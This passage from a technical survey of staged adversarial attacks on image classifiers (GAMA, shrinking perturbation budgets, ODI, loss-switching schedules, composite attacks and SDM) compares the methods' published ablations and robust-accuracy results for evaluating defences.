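| Total at λ = 2 | −1.24 | +0.96 | +0.32 | −0.04 |

The margin alone pushes the image towards class 2, although that class's probability has fallen since the start. With $\lambda = 50$, the attack pushes towards class 3, whose probability has almost doubled. This is the better direction if the boundary with class 3 is nearer.

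However, the extra term doesn't depend on which class is true, so it can also favour the wrong image. Suppose a clean image has probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, with the true class first. One perturbed image has probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, and another has 0.30, 0.45 and 0.25. Only the second is misclassified, but its squared distance from the clean output is 0.02, compared with 0.38 for the first. The full loss favours the correctly classified image until $\lambda$ falls below about 2.8 at step 25, so the weight has to decrease during the attack.

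Sriramanan and colleagues say the term smooths the loss, as in graduated optimisation. They illustrate this by maximising $1 - x(x-2)(x+1)^2$, which has a low peak at $x = -1$ and a much higher one at about 1.37. Adding $(x+2)^2$ leaves a single peak at about 1.70. As the weight of the added term falls from 1 to 0, this peak moves back to 1.37, so a search that starts on the left no longer stops at −1.

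This differs from the smoothing that Hazan and colleagues studied, which averages a function over nearby points. The added square tilts the function to the right, which helps because the higher peak happens to be there. If the added term were $(x-2)^2$, a search from the left would still end at the low peak.

### How gradual is the fade?

The margin gives the true class and its strongest rival weights of −1 and +1. The extra term gives a class a weight larger than 1 in magnitude once its probability has changed by more than $1/(2\lambda)$. That threshold is one percentage point at $\lambda = 50$ and about two points halfway through the fade. It reaches 12.5 points at step 24 and 25 points at step 25, and then the term vanishes. If the probabilities have moved by about ten points, the extra term dominates until the last few steps of the fade. So although the loss changes steadily, the direction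 of the attack may change almost as suddenly as in a two-stage attack.

The step size makes the process even less gradual. It stays at $2\varepsilon$ for about the first 60 steps, then falls to a tenth and later a hundredth of that value. As in Margin Decomposition, a single step of $2\varepsilon$ can carry the attack across the whole allowed set, whereas continuation moves from each solution to a nearby one.

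### What the fading term adds

Sriramanan and colleagues tested GAMA on ten CIFAR-10 defences, one of them their own. With one run of 100 steps for every attack, GAMA gave a lower robust accuracy than each of its untargeted rivals on all ten:

| Rival attack | GAMA's lead, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Auto-PGD on cross-entropy | 1.74 to 4.57 |
| Auto-PGD on DLR | 0.88 to 3.10 |
| FAB | 0.31 to 1.07 |

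FAB came closest to GAMA but needed about six times as much computing time. A single GAMA run also beat the best of five runs of either FAB or Auto-PGD with the DLR loss.

GAMA differs from these rivals in more than its fading term. The team's ablation adds its components one at a time, on a wide network trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training:

| Attack, one run of 100 steps | Robust accuracy | Gain over the row above |
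|---|---|---|
| PGD on cross-entropy | 55.61% | |
| PGD on the margin between logits | 54.19% | 1.42 |
| PGD on the margin between probabilities | 53.94% | 0.25 |
| The same, with the fading term | 53.73% | 0.21 |
| Full GAMA | 53.29% | 0.44 |

The accompanying text implies that the last gain comes from the random start at the limits of the budget. The fading term accounts for 0.21 points, or 21 of the 10,000 test images. On the same network, Auto-PGD on DLR left 54.18% accuracy and FAB left 53.92%. PGD on the margin between probabilities, which uses a single loss, had therefore already beaten Auto-PGD and almost matched FAB.

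A test on the team's own defence isolates the term's effect better because it varies only the term's weight and how long it takes to fade. ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

| Extra term | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.40% | 30.14% |
| From 50 to zero over 25 steps | 47.76% | 29.24% |
| From 100 to zero over 25 steps | 47.92% | 29.34% |
| From 50 to zero over 50 steps | 47.88% | 29.40% |
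| From 50 to zero over 100 steps | 50.64% | 32.22% |
| Constant, at 10 for CIFAR-10 and 20 for ImageNet-100 | 49.78% | 32.80% |

The default fade gained 0.64 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on ImageNet-100. These gains may not carry over to other models, because the team trained this defence with the same squared-distance term. With cross-entropy in place of the margin, the default fade gained only 0.13 and 0.08 points. Cross-entropy already accounts for every wrong class, which may leave less for the extra term to add.

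Fading out the extra term over the whole run is worse than using no extra term, by more than two points on both datasets. When the step size first drops, $\lambda$ is still about 20, so a change of only 2.5 points in a class is enough for the extra term to outweigh the margin. The attack therefore spends its large steps mostly on the wrong objective. By the time the margin outweighs the extra term, the steps are too small to move the image far.

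Sriramanan and colleagues also plotted accuracy and cross-entropy during the attack on a smaller TRADES network. GAMA reached lower accuracy and higher cross-entropy than an attack on the margin alone. They say the decay over the first 25 steps is crucial for cross-entropy to rise. In their account, the extra term provides a good starting point and keeps the attack from stalling at local maxima of the margin, but the attack must then switch to the margin alone. The fall in accuracy supports this better than the rise in cross-entropy, because higher cross-entropy does not necessarily mean more errors. Curves for a whole test set cannot show whether individual runs stalled.

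The term did not help in short runs. With ten steps and a constant weight, it left 54.96% accuracy on the wide TRADES network, compared with 54.87% without it. GAMA also does not overcome badly masked gradients. On one MNIST defence trained with single-step attacks, GAMA left 87.27% accuracy, while Square Attack, which uses no gradients, left 79.66%.

### Starting with too large a budget

An attacker can also keep the loss fixed and relax the constraint. Croce and Hein (2021) do this in *Mind the Box* under the $\ell_1$ norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all the pixel values. Their usual limit on CIFAR-10 is 12, which is enough to take 12 pixel values from zero to full brightness, or to change all 3,072 values by about one brightness level out of 255.

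One $\ell_1$ attack starts with a budget larger than the target $\varepsilon$ and reduces it in stages. It uses $3\varepsilon$ for the first 30% of its steps, $2\varepsilon$ for the next 30% and $\varepsilon$ for the last 40%. With a target budget of 12, a 100-step run has 30 steps at 36, 30 at 24 and 40 at 12. Before each reduction, the attack projects its current result into the smaller set and continues from there. The highest loss is expected to lie on low-dimensional faces of the allowed set, where many pixel values are unchanged. An attack may need many steps to find such points, but in a larger $\ell_1$ ball the same points lie in the interior.

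Under the $\ell_1$ norm, this projection removes small changes. Suppose an attack has changed three pixel values by 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, a total of 1.8, and the new budget is 0.9. If the changes leave all three values within the brightness range, the projection subtracts 0.3 from each change, which gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0. The large early budget lets the attack try changes to many pixel values, and each reduction keeps the largest changes. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the projection clips each change separately, so the same pixels usually stay changed in the same directions.

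Croce and Hein compared the shrinking budget with a fixed one on two models, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and 100 steps on the cross-entropy loss. The shrinking budget produced a higher loss and a lower robust accuracy, but they show the difference only as curves. Their tables compare the shrinking version with other attacks. With 100 steps, it was stronger than SLIDE, an earlier $\ell_1$ form of PGD, on 11 of 12 models, by 1.4 to 11.7 points. SLIDE was stronger by 8.1 points on the twelfth model, which has obfuscated gradients. The shrinking version also uses a more accurate projection and adapts both its step size and the number of pixel values it changes at each step, so the shrinking budget accounts for an unknown part of its lead.

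A large early budget has a drawback, because images from the first 60% of the run may exceed the real budget and so don't count as results. Croce and Hein kept the budget fixed when they used their attack for adversarial training, with only ten steps per image.

### Shrinking the budget for segmentation

A semantic segmentation model assigns a class to every pixel, so an attack has to change more than 100,000 predictions at once. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, Croce, Singh and Hein (2023) noticed that attacks at a fixed $\ell_\infty$ budget sometimes got stuck whichever loss they used. Larger budgets eventually reduced accuracy to zero, so the researchers concluded that the gradients were sound and the problem was in the search.

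Their attack spends 90 of its 300 steps at $2\varepsilon$, 90 at $1.5\varepsilon$ and 120 at $\varepsilon$. They compared this schedule with 300 steps at a fixed budget and with three random restarts of 100 steps, for several losses. At budgets of 8/255 and 12/255, the shrinking schedule gave the lowest accuracy in almost every case, with larger gains at 12/255. This is the best evidence for a shrinking budget, because the loss and total number of steps were the same across schedules. However, the main comparison covers only one robust model, and the gains again appear only in a plot.

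Another comparison on the same model gives a rough idea of the scale. SegPGD is an earlier segmentation attack, and the masked cross-entropy counts only pixels that the model still classifies correctly:

| Budget | Pixel accuracy under SegPGD | Under masked cross-entropy with a shrinking budget |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 88.7% | 89.2% |
| 8/255 | 74.2% | 74.0% |
| 12/255 | 45.3% | 31.5% |

These figures combine the effects of the schedule and the new loss, which together made almost no difference at 8/255 but lowered accuracy by 13.8 points at 12/255.

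The step size may also explain some of the benefit. Each phase starts a new Auto-PGD run, which presumably resets the step size to a large value relative to the current budget. The three random restarts also reset it, but they discard the previous run's progress. A cleaner control would run three phases at the real budget, each starting where the previous one ended.

### When the projection undoes the progress

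A larger budget can lead an attack towards errors outside the real budget. In the earlier one-dimensional example, the margin rises slowly to the right but is still negative at the limit of 2, and the only errors within the budget lie on the left. If the attacker doubles the budget and maximises the margin, the attack moves right to 4, where the margin is +0.8. Projection onto the real budget returns it to 2, where the margin is −0.2 and the model is correct. The margin still rises to the right at that point, so the attack stays there for the remaining steps.

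The attack found an error in the larger set, but that error didn't help it search the smaller one. Reducing the budget in several steps can help if a good solution moves only slightly at each step. It doesn't help in this example, because the margin on the right becomes negative at a budget of 2.4, so the attack would have to cross to the other side as soon as the budget fell below that.

### Fading a penalty on the number of changes

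Zhu, Chen and Wang (2021), in *Sparse and Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via a Homotopy Algorithm*, apply continuation, which mathematicians also call homotopy, to a different goal. They want to fool a model by changing as few pixel values as possible, each by no more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. For a perturbation $\delta$ and an attack loss $f$ that falls as the attack gets closer to success, they solve

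$$\min_{\delta}\; f(x + \delta) + \lambda \|\delta\|_0 \qquad \text{with } \|\delta\|_\infty \le 0.05$$

The term $\|\delta\|_0$ is the number of changed values. At the start, $\lambda$ is so large that almost no change is worth its penalty. The attack then lowers $\lambda$ in stages, each starting from the previous stage's perturbation, until the model misclassifies the input. This is the reverse of shrinking a budget, because the penalty allows very few changes at first and more in later stages.

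Within a stage, the algorithm takes a gradient step and then resets small changes to zero. If the stepped change $s_i$ is within bounds, it survives only if

$$s_i^2 > \frac{2\lambda}{L}$$

where $1/L$ is the step size. With $L = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.0008$, the threshold is 0.04, so a change of 0.03 disappears. At $\lambda = 0.0002$ the threshold is 0.02, and the same change survives.

A small reduction in $\lambda$ can still make the number of changed values jump, so Zhu and colleagues limit how many new values each stage may change. When the average change is well below 0.05, they also try to escape poor local minima by lowering the loss while adjusting only the values already changed.

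Their ablation compares the complete attack with the fading penalty alone and with a fixed penalty chosen by binary search. All three fooled the undefended test models every time, so the number of changed values is the measure of success:

| Attack | Changed values, CIFAR-10 | Changed values, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty, chosen by search | 283 | 13,582 |
| Fading penalty alone | 223 | 16,343 |
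| Fading penalty with the limit and escape step | 168 | 2,889 |

On CIFAR-10, fading alone changed 21% fewer values than the fixed penalty, but on ImageNet it changed 20% more. The large improvement on ImageNet came from the limit and the escape step, which Zhu and colleagues added at the same time, so the ablation does not separate their effects. The complete attack is effective, but these results are weak evidence for fading itself. Changing a problem slowly may not be enough, because continuation also needs the solution to move gradually, and here the solution can jump even when $\lambda$ changes only a little.

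### Is a gradual change better than an abrupt one?

An abrupt switch requires choosing a first loss and when to stop using it. A fading term also requires a starting weight, and the right settings can depend on the data. For MNIST, Sriramanan and colleagues lowered the starting weight from 50 to 5 and doubled the fade to 50 steps. A shrinking budget requires choosing a set of radii and the share of steps for each. For segmentation, Croce and colleagues kept the shares from the $\ell_1$ attack but used smaller radii relative to the real budget.

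Both kinds of schedule fail if they reach the real problem too late. An abrupt switch can also come too early, before the first loss has taken the attack to a useful region. The small differences between fades of 25 and 50 steps suggest that a fade is less sensitive to timing. Doubling the starting weight also made little difference, so the rate of the fade seems to matter less than finishing it while the steps are still large.

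None of these experiments tests a gradual change against an abrupt one on equal terms. GAMA could be used for a simple test. Its weights add up to 650 over the 25-step fade, the same total as a constant weight of 50 held for 13 steps and then dropped to zero. An attacker could run both versions with the same starting points, step sizes and total number of steps. If the abrupt version did as well, the benefit would come from the early change of direction, and the fade would be unnecessary.

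## Does the gain come from variety rather than order?

Staged attacks also beat single-loss attacks on ordinary robust models that were not chosen for having imbalanced gradients. This suggests a simpler explanation, which is that each change of loss moves the search to a new region, and searching more varied points gives the attack more chances to find an error. If this were the whole explanation, the choice of losses would matter only to the extent that they differ, and their order would not matter.

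### Starting in a random direction

Output Diversified Initialization (ODI) relies on variety more than any other staged attack because it picks its first loss at random. Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, draw a weight $w_i$ between −1 and 1 for each of the $K$ classes and maximise the weighted sum of the logits:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{S(x)}\Big(x^t + \eta \, \mathrm{sign}\Big(\nabla_x \sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i z_i(x^t)\Big)\Big)$$

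The attack starts from random noise within the budget, takes two of these steps with $\eta = \varepsilon$, and then switches to a normal loss such as the margin. It draws new weights at every restart.

The opening losses of Margin Decomposition are special cases of this sum. A weight of −1 on the true class and 0 on the others gives $-z_y$, and a weight of 1 on the strongest wrong class gives $z_{\max}$. ODI's weights don't depend on which class is true. In half of the restarts, the true class gets a positive weight, so the first stage tends to raise the logit that the attack must later lower.

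Tashiro and colleagues compared starting points on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. For each of 100 images, they generated ten starting points and measured how far apart the resulting logits were:

| Starting points | Mean distance between the logits |
|---|---|
| Uniform random noise | 0.38 |
| Random noise, then two steps of PGD | 0.43 |
| ODI | 6.41 |

Random noise leaves the outputs nearly alike because thousands of small pixel changes mostly cancel out. Two steps of PGD add little variety because they push every start in much the same direction. ODI gets its variety by giving each start a different objective.

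The team then attacked three robust models with PGD on the margin, using 20 restarts. Both versions had the same number of steps, so ODI's two steps replaced two steps on the margin:

| Dataset | Steps per run | Robust accuracy, random starts | Robust accuracy, ODI |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 40 | 90.31% | 90.21% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 46.06% | 44.45% |
| ImageNet | 50 | 43.5% | 42.3% |

The ODI result on CIFAR-10 took 400 steps per image, while a carefully tuned PGD attack from earlier work took 180,000 steps to reach 44.51%. Tashiro and colleagues suggest that ODI gained least on MNIST because that model is closer to linear, so varied inputs already give fairly varied outputs.

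Step size is unlikely to explain ODI's gain on CIFAR-10, even though ODI's steps there were four times as large as the PGD steps. In a sensitivity test, the team varied the number of first-stage steps from 2 to 16 and their size from $\varepsilon$ down to $\varepsilon/8$, which is smaller than the PGD step. Mean robust accuracy stayed between 44.42% and 44.47%.

However, ODI needs restarts. The first restart was sometimes worse than an ordinary random start because, according to Tashiro and colleagues, a random direction can lead to a poor local maximum. With more restarts, at least one direction is likely to be useful. So a staged attack that helps in a single run must do something more reliable than move in a random direction.

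### Switching between standard losses

Antoniou and colleagues tested changes of loss in single runs. They divide a run of $T$ steps into $K$ stages of equal length, and use the loss

$$L^{(t)} = L_k \quad \text{for} \quad \frac{(k-1)T}{K} \le t < \frac{kT}{K}$$

where $k$ is the number of the stage. With 100 steps, a two-stage run switches at step 50, and a three-stage run switches after about 33 and 67 steps. The losses are cross-entropy, the margin and DLR.

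The main test leaves out almost everything else that might strengthen an attack. Every run starts from the clean image and uses a fixed step of $\varepsilon/4$, with no momentum and no restarts. The reduction in robust accuracy from switching from cross-entropy to the margin, compared with the better of the two losses used for all 100 steps, was:

| Dataset | Models | Average reduction, in points | Range |
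|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 15 | 1.05 | 0.43 to 2.06 |
| CIFAR-100 | 6 | 0.84 | 0.42 to 1.41 |
| ImageNet | 4 | 2.08 | 1.68 to 2.64 |

This is cleaner evidence that changing the loss helps than the main Margin Decomposition results, where the step size changed too. The runs also involve no randomness.

Adding a third stage made almost no difference. Using cross-entropy, then the margin loss, then DLR gave results within 0.07 points of cross-entropy followed by DLR on every model. Antoniou and colleagues suggest that the shorter stages may end before each loss has stopped improving. Another likely reason is that the margin loss and DLR are similar. The number of switches seems to matter less than how much the losses differ.

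On the 15 CIFAR-10 models, the three-stage attack also beat the untargeted versions of all three gradient-based components of AutoAttack, given 100 steps each. Its lead over the best of them ranged from 0.11 to 1.08 points and averaged 0.42. Two of those components adapt their step size and use momentum, so changing the loss helped more here than using a better optimiser.

The team measured a jump in step length after a switch, which fits the variety explanation but supports it only weakly. On a CIFAR-10 image, a step that moves all 3,072 values by 2/255 has a Euclidean length of about 0.43. Shorter steps mean that many values are stuck at their limits, so the jump mainly shows that pixel values have started moving again.

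### Two losses without a sequence

If variety is what matters, an attacker should be able to get much of the gain by running the two losses separately. Antoniou and colleagues tried this by spending 50 steps on cross-entropy and 50 on the margin, both from the clean image, and counting an image as broken if either run succeeded. They also maximised a weighted sum of the two losses for 100 steps. The average reductions on the 15 CIFAR-10 models, again compared with the better single loss, were:

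| How the attack combines cross-entropy and the margin | Average reduction, in points |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum, with the better of two weightings for each model | 0.16 |
| Two separate runs of 50 steps | 0.77 |
| One run, with cross-entropy before the margin | 1.05 |

Nearly three quarters of the gain remains when neither run uses the other's result. Attacking with a weighted sum of the same two losses, which follows a single search path, gains little. These results favour the variety explanation, because some images are vulnerable to one loss and some to the other, so two short searches succeed on more images than one long search.

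The remaining 0.28 points come from starting the margin steps where the cross-entropy steps end instead of at the clean image, provided that the attack keeps every misclassified image it finds along the way. This starting point is the only difference between the staged attack and the separate runs. Their 50 cross-entropy steps are identical, because both start from the clean image and follow the same rule. The benefit appears on all 15 models and ranges from 0.11 to 0.46 points.

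### Against the two-stage and fading attacks

Antoniou and colleagues use the variety explanation to question why two older attacks work. Margin Decomposition starts with a single logit to avoid imbalanced gradients. Every loss in the three-stage attack contains several logits, so the attack should suffer from imbalance, yet it did at least as well as Margin Decomposition on most models. The team concludes that Margin Decomposition may work simply because it switches losses. They suggest something similar about GAMA, whose fading term changes the loss at each of the first 25 steps, but say this needs more experiments.

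To make the comparison fairer, they gave the three-stage attack each rival's type of step-size schedule. These are the results on the 15 CIFAR-10 models, with 100 steps per run:

| Rival | Restarts | Three-stage attack stronger | Equal | Rival stronger | Average lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAMA | none | 11 | 2 | 2 | 0.13 |
| GAMA | 5 | 13 | 1 | 1 | 0.14 |
| Margin Decomposition | none | 13 | 0 | 2 | 0.12 |
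| Margin Decomposition | 5 | 12 | 1 | 2 | 0.10 |

In the runs without restarts, more than half of the three-stage attack's lead over GAMA comes from a single model, on which GAMA was 1.10 points weaker. The test also slightly favours the three-stage attack over Margin Decomposition, because the three-stage attack's step size returns to $2\varepsilon$ twice during a run and Margin Decomposition's returns only once. The paper's appendix places Margin Decomposition's switch at step 50, although Ma and colleagues had found that about 20 steps worked best on the most imbalanced defences. The later comparison on 29 models, in which Margin Decomposition won more often, put the switch at step 25.

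The similar results fit the idea that any sufficiently different opening loss can produce the gain. They are weaker evidence about imbalanced gradients, because the 15 models include none of the four defences on which Ma and colleagues found the largest effects. An opening loss designed for imbalanced gradients could be unnecessary on ordinary models but still help on those four.

The step-size schedules also mattered much less here than on the imbalanced defences. Replacing the fixed step with the cosine schedule lowered robust accuracy under the three-stage attack by only 0.15 points on average.

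### Letting a search choose the sequence

A search algorithm can try many attack orders without a theory of which should work. In *Composite Adversarial Attacks*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2020) built sequences in which each attack starts from the previous one's output. If the accumulated change exceeds the overall budget, the method projects the image back within it before the next attack begins.

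For $\ell_\infty$ attacks, each place in the sequence can hold one of six attacks or none. The search also chooses among eight budgets and eight step counts for each place, so there are about 90 million possible sequences of three. A genetic algorithm started with 20 random sequences and bred ten new ones in each of 40 generations. It favoured sequences that broke more images with fewer gradient computations.

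On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the search settled on this sequence:

| Place | Loss | Steps | Gradient computations per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Margin towards each of nine wrong classes | 50 per class | 450 |
| 2 | Margin towards each of nine wrong classes | 25 per class | 225 |
| 3 | Untargeted margin | 125 | 125 |

Mao and colleagues' sequence is a poor example of variety among losses. They say that the search prefers diverse attacks and that the last attack complements earlier ones based on cross-entropy. But according to the formula in their appendix, the targeted attacks also maximise margins, and the sequence uses the same attack twice in a row. Trying nine target classes does provide variety of another kind.

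The team also searched for a good ensemble, which runs its attacks separately and succeeds if any of them does. The best ensemble combined the targeted margin, cross-entropy and the untargeted margin. It used the same 800 gradient computations per image as the sequence, but the sequence gave lower robust accuracy on all seven CIFAR-10 defences, by 0.20 to 0.86 points. Antoniou and colleagues also found that continuing a run helps, but this comparison is less exact because the ensemble contains different attacks.

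The sequence also beat AutoAttack on all seven defences, by 0.07 to 0.68 points, using about a sixth as many gradient computations. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) puts the improvement at up to 1% and extends the search to loss functions and the way the attack processes the network. On ImageNet, the reported gain over AutoAttack was about two points, but figures such as 40.03% cannot come from the 1,000 images that Mao and colleagues describe.

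Random sequences of attacks did badly in this setting. On the network used for the search, the best of 100 random sequences left 52.09% robust accuracy, compared with 50.12% for the best single attack and 49.18% for the sequence from the genetic algorithm. Many random sequences probably contained weak attacks or small budgets, which variety alone does not make up for. *A Multi-objective Memetic Algorithm for Auto Adversarial Attack Optimization Design* (2022), which describes a related search, notes that a sequence performs far worse if none of its attacks uses the full budget, so the search starts with sequences that give every attack the maximum budget.

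The largest drops in accuracy came from attacks that did not share a small limit on distortion. Two defences kept nearly 100% accuracy against each available attack alone but fell to around zero against sequences such as two fog effects followed by a black-box attack. The distortions accumulate, so a sequence can change an image more than any single attack in it. The result therefore does not show that a sequence searches a fixed set of allowed changes more effectively.

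### Does the discovered order carry over?

Mao and colleagues applied the sequence found on CIFAR-10 to other adversarially trained networks and datasets, then repeated the search for each one. The first three rows below show different architectures on CIFAR-10. SVHN is a dataset of house number photographs.

| Target | AutoAttack | Original sequence | New sequence | Last loss in the new sequence |
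|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 42.41% | 42.22% | 42.13% | Cross-entropy |
| DenseNet | 50.27% | 49.90% | 49.90% | Untargeted margin |
| Inception | 48.12% | 47.67% | 47.61% | Cross-entropy |
| SVHN | 56.36% | 55.91% | 55.74% | Untargeted margin |
| MNIST | 88.61% | 88.32% | 88.24% | Margin towards each wrong class |
| CIFAR-100 | 17.84% | 17.59% | 17.54% | Cross-entropy, with momentum |

The original sequence transferred well. It beat AutoAttack on all six targets, and a new search improved on it by at most 0.17 points. On DenseNet, the search found the same sequence.

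Every new sequence started with the targeted margin, but the final losses varied. On VGG16, Inception and CIFAR-100, the search chose sequences that ended with cross-entropy, the reverse of the order that worked in the experiments by Antoniou and colleagues. Those sequences gained only 0.05 to 0.09 points over the original, and the new sequences also had different budgets or numbers of steps. The choice of final loss may hardly matter once a strong first stage has caused the classifier to mislabel most of the vulnerable images.

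Mao and colleagues did not test the sequence they found in other orders, so its success does not show that its order is better than any other. The first attack may come first only because it is the strongest one available. The method keeps successes from every stage, so a strong attack could contribute as much later in the sequence.

### Guidance from a hidden layer

Variety can also come from inside the network. In *LAFEAT*, Yu, Gao and Xu train a small extra classifier on the features of a hidden layer, leaving the original model unchanged. They then attack this classifier and the model's real output together.

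Let $z$ be the model's logits and $u$ the hidden classifier's. The attack maximises the cross-entropy of the combined logits

$$(1-\beta)\,\frac{z}{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i} + \beta\,\frac{u}{u_y - \max_{i \ne y} u_i}$$

where $\beta$ is the weight on the hidden layer. Each fraction divides the logits by the true class's lead, so neither classifier dominates merely because its logits are larger. If the hidden classifier misclassifies the current image, $\beta$ drops to zero for that step, and the attack concentrates on the model's real output.

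This creates a sequence, but its timing depends on the image. The loss might switch after five steps for one image and never for another, and the hidden layer returns to the loss if its classifier becomes correct again. The attack also uses only one hidden layer, usually the second-to-last block of the network, rather than moving through the layers in order. It repeats the run with several values of $\beta$.

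With six values of $\beta$ and every wrong class as a target, the attack takes at most 6,000 gradient steps per image. It gave lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack on all 24 CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 defences tested. The difference was at most 0.17 percentage points on 16 of them and between 0.22 and 2.26 points on the other eight. Those eight include Feature Scattering, Adversarial Interpolation and Sense, three of the defences with strongly imbalanced gradients. A hidden layer may provide a useful attack direction where the output's gradient is misleading.

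Yu and colleagues tested every combination of four components: the hidden layer, their scaled loss, a decreasing step size and multiple targets. Adding the hidden layer gave the largest average improvement in every case. However, the hidden-layer component includes the search over $\beta$, so adding it also gives the attack several different runs. The experiment supports using varied objectives, but it does not separate the effect of the hidden features from that of the extra runs. It also does not test the rule that drops the hidden layer partway through.

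### Reversing the losses

The most direct evidence on order comes from a second experiment by Antoniou and colleagues, who swapped the two stages on all 15 CIFAR-10 models. Both versions run 50 steps on cross-entropy and 50 on the margin loss. If the gain came only from using two different losses, the results should be about equal.

Putting cross-entropy first was better on every model, by 0.21 to 0.94 points and by 0.40 on average. The 0.94-point difference depends on an accuracy of 64.80% that looks like a misprint for 64.30%, and without that model the largest difference is 0.66 points. Cross-entropy before DLR also beat the reverse order on every model, by 0.28 to 0.91 points. These results support an effect of order much more broadly than the swapped-stage test of Margin Decomposition, which covered one defence.

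The reversed attack still beat the better single loss by 0.65 points on average, so more than half of the gain remains when the order is reversed. But it did slightly worse than two separate runs on all 15 models, by 0.12 points on average. Its 50 steps on the margin are the same as those in the separate run, so the end of the margin stage must be a slightly worse starting point for cross-entropy than the clean image. Continuing a run can therefore help or hurt, depending on which loss comes first.

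One possible reason is that cross-entropy lowers the true class's score relative to all the other classes, so the margin stage can then target whichever is closest. The margin loss targets one class at a time, and if that class is the wrong one, switching to cross-entropy may not redirect the attack. Nobody has tested this by recording which classes the attack targets before and after the switch.

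Variety might also explain part of the order effect, if starting with cross-entropy leads the attack through more varied points than starting with the margin loss. Antoniou and colleagues did not plot step lengths for the reversed order, so their measurements cannot show whether it does. They also gave both losses equal time, so they did not test whether a much shorter margin stage would do the same harm.

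## What does a five-stage attack on ranked labels add?

Running the cross-entropy loss before the margin loss beat the reverse order on all 15 CIFAR-10 models that Antoniou and colleagues tested. Sequential Difference Maximization (SDM) follows much the same order but has five stages, and each of the last three lowers the score of a different wrong class. *Sequential Difference Maximization* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the attack, and Liu and colleagues extended the tests in a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning.

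### Cycles, stages and steps

SDM starts from the clean image. Each stage takes $T$ sign steps of a fixed size on one loss, and $N$ stages in a set order form a cycle. The attack runs the cycle $C$ times, for a total of $C \times N \times T$ steps. The recommended settings always use five stages per cycle. A 10-step run has one cycle with two steps per stage, a 100-step run has two cycles with ten steps per stage, and a 500-step run has four cycles with 25 steps per stage.

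Liu and colleagues describe each stage as starting from the best solution of the previous one, but their printed algorithm passes on the last image of each stage and returns the last image of the whole run. Each new cycle restarts with the first loss, which can undo a success unless the attacker saves every misclassified image.

### The loss in each stage

The first stage maximises $-P_y$, the negative of the true class's probability, which with sign steps is the same as PGD on cross-entropy.

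Let $P_{\max}$ be the largest wrong-class probability and $P_{(n)}$ the $n$-th largest of all the probabilities. Stage $n$, for $n$ from 2 to 5, maximises what Liu and colleagues call the Directional Probability Difference Ratio:

$$L_n = \frac{P_{\max} - P_y}{\varphi - s\,(P_{\max} - P_{(n)} - \varphi) + \zeta}, \qquad \varphi = \tfrac{1}{2}\max\,(P_{\max} - P_{(n)})$$

Here $s$ is the sign of $P_{\max} - P_y$, and $\zeta = 10^{-10}$ prevents division by zero. While the model is still correct, $s = -1$ and $\varphi$ cancels out:

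$$L_n = \frac{P_{\max} - P_y}{P_{\max} - P_{(n)} + \zeta}$$

For a correctly classified image, the strongest wrong class ranks second, so $P_{(2)}$ and $P_{\max}$ are equal. The denominator in stage 2 is therefore $\zeta$, and the loss is $P_{\max} - P_y$ multiplied by ten billion. The multiplier doesn't affect sign steps, so until the attack succeeds, stage 2 is equivalent to maximising the plain margin between probabilities. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* had already proposed a probability margin as the loss for a whole attack in 2024.

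Once the model errs, the denominator becomes $2\varphi - (P_{\max} - P_{(n)}) + \zeta$, and the value of $\varphi$ matters. Neither paper defines what the maximum in its formula runs over. For one image and a given $n$ there is only one difference to take, and if that is the maximum, the denominator is $\zeta$ and the loss is again a multiple of the margin. If the maximum runs over a batch of images, the loss for one image depends on which others the attacker processes with it. If it means the largest possible difference, $2\varphi$ equals 1. This ambiguity affects only images that already fool the model. (The explanation of the loss in the 2026 paper wrongly leaves $\varphi$ in the denominator before success, while the 2025 paper gives the correct expression.)

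### How the stages differ

Take the image with a cross-entropy of 1.196 that failed to fool the model. Its true class has a probability of 30.25%, and the next four classes have 20.24%, 9.83%, 9.35% and 8.69%. The gradient of each loss is a weighted sum of the gradients of the ten logits. The table gives the weights, calculated from the formulas above and scaled so that the true class always has −1:

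| Stage | Value of the loss | True class | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Other five together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.30 | −1 | +0.29 | +0.14 | +0.13 | +0.12 | +0.31 |
| 2 | about −1,000,000,000 | −1 | +0.82 | +0.04 | +0.03 | +0.03 | +0.08 |
| 3 | −0.96 | −1 | +1.31 | −0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.92 | −1 | +1.28 | 0 | −0.28 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | −0.87 | −1 | +1.25 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 |

Stage 1 raises all the wrong classes, and stage 2 concentrates on the strongest. Stages 3 to 5 push the strongest wrong class up harder and push one of its competitors down. The attack re-ranks the classes at every step, so the class in third place can change during stage 3.

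The ratio is closely related to the DLR loss from AutoAttack. Suppose an attacker computes DLR from probabilities instead of logits and calls the result $D$. For a correctly classified image, ignoring $\zeta$,

$$L_3 = \frac{D}{1 + D}$$

This function rises steadily as $D$ goes from −1 to 0, so the two losses have the same gradient signs, and stage 3 is DLR on probabilities until it succeeds. For the image in the table, $D$ is −0.49 and $L_3$ is −0.96. Stage 4 replaces the third-ranked class with the fourth, and stage 5 replaces it with the fifth. Liu and colleagues mention DLR as an alternative to their method and consider it prone to local optima.

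Using probabilities instead of logits changes the direction. With ordinary DLR, the weights for this image would be +1.56 on the second class and −0.56 on the third, so SDM pushes the third class down less. Near the decision boundary, the weight on the lower-ranked class shrinks towards zero, as it does with DLR, so stages 2 to 5 take nearly the same steps.

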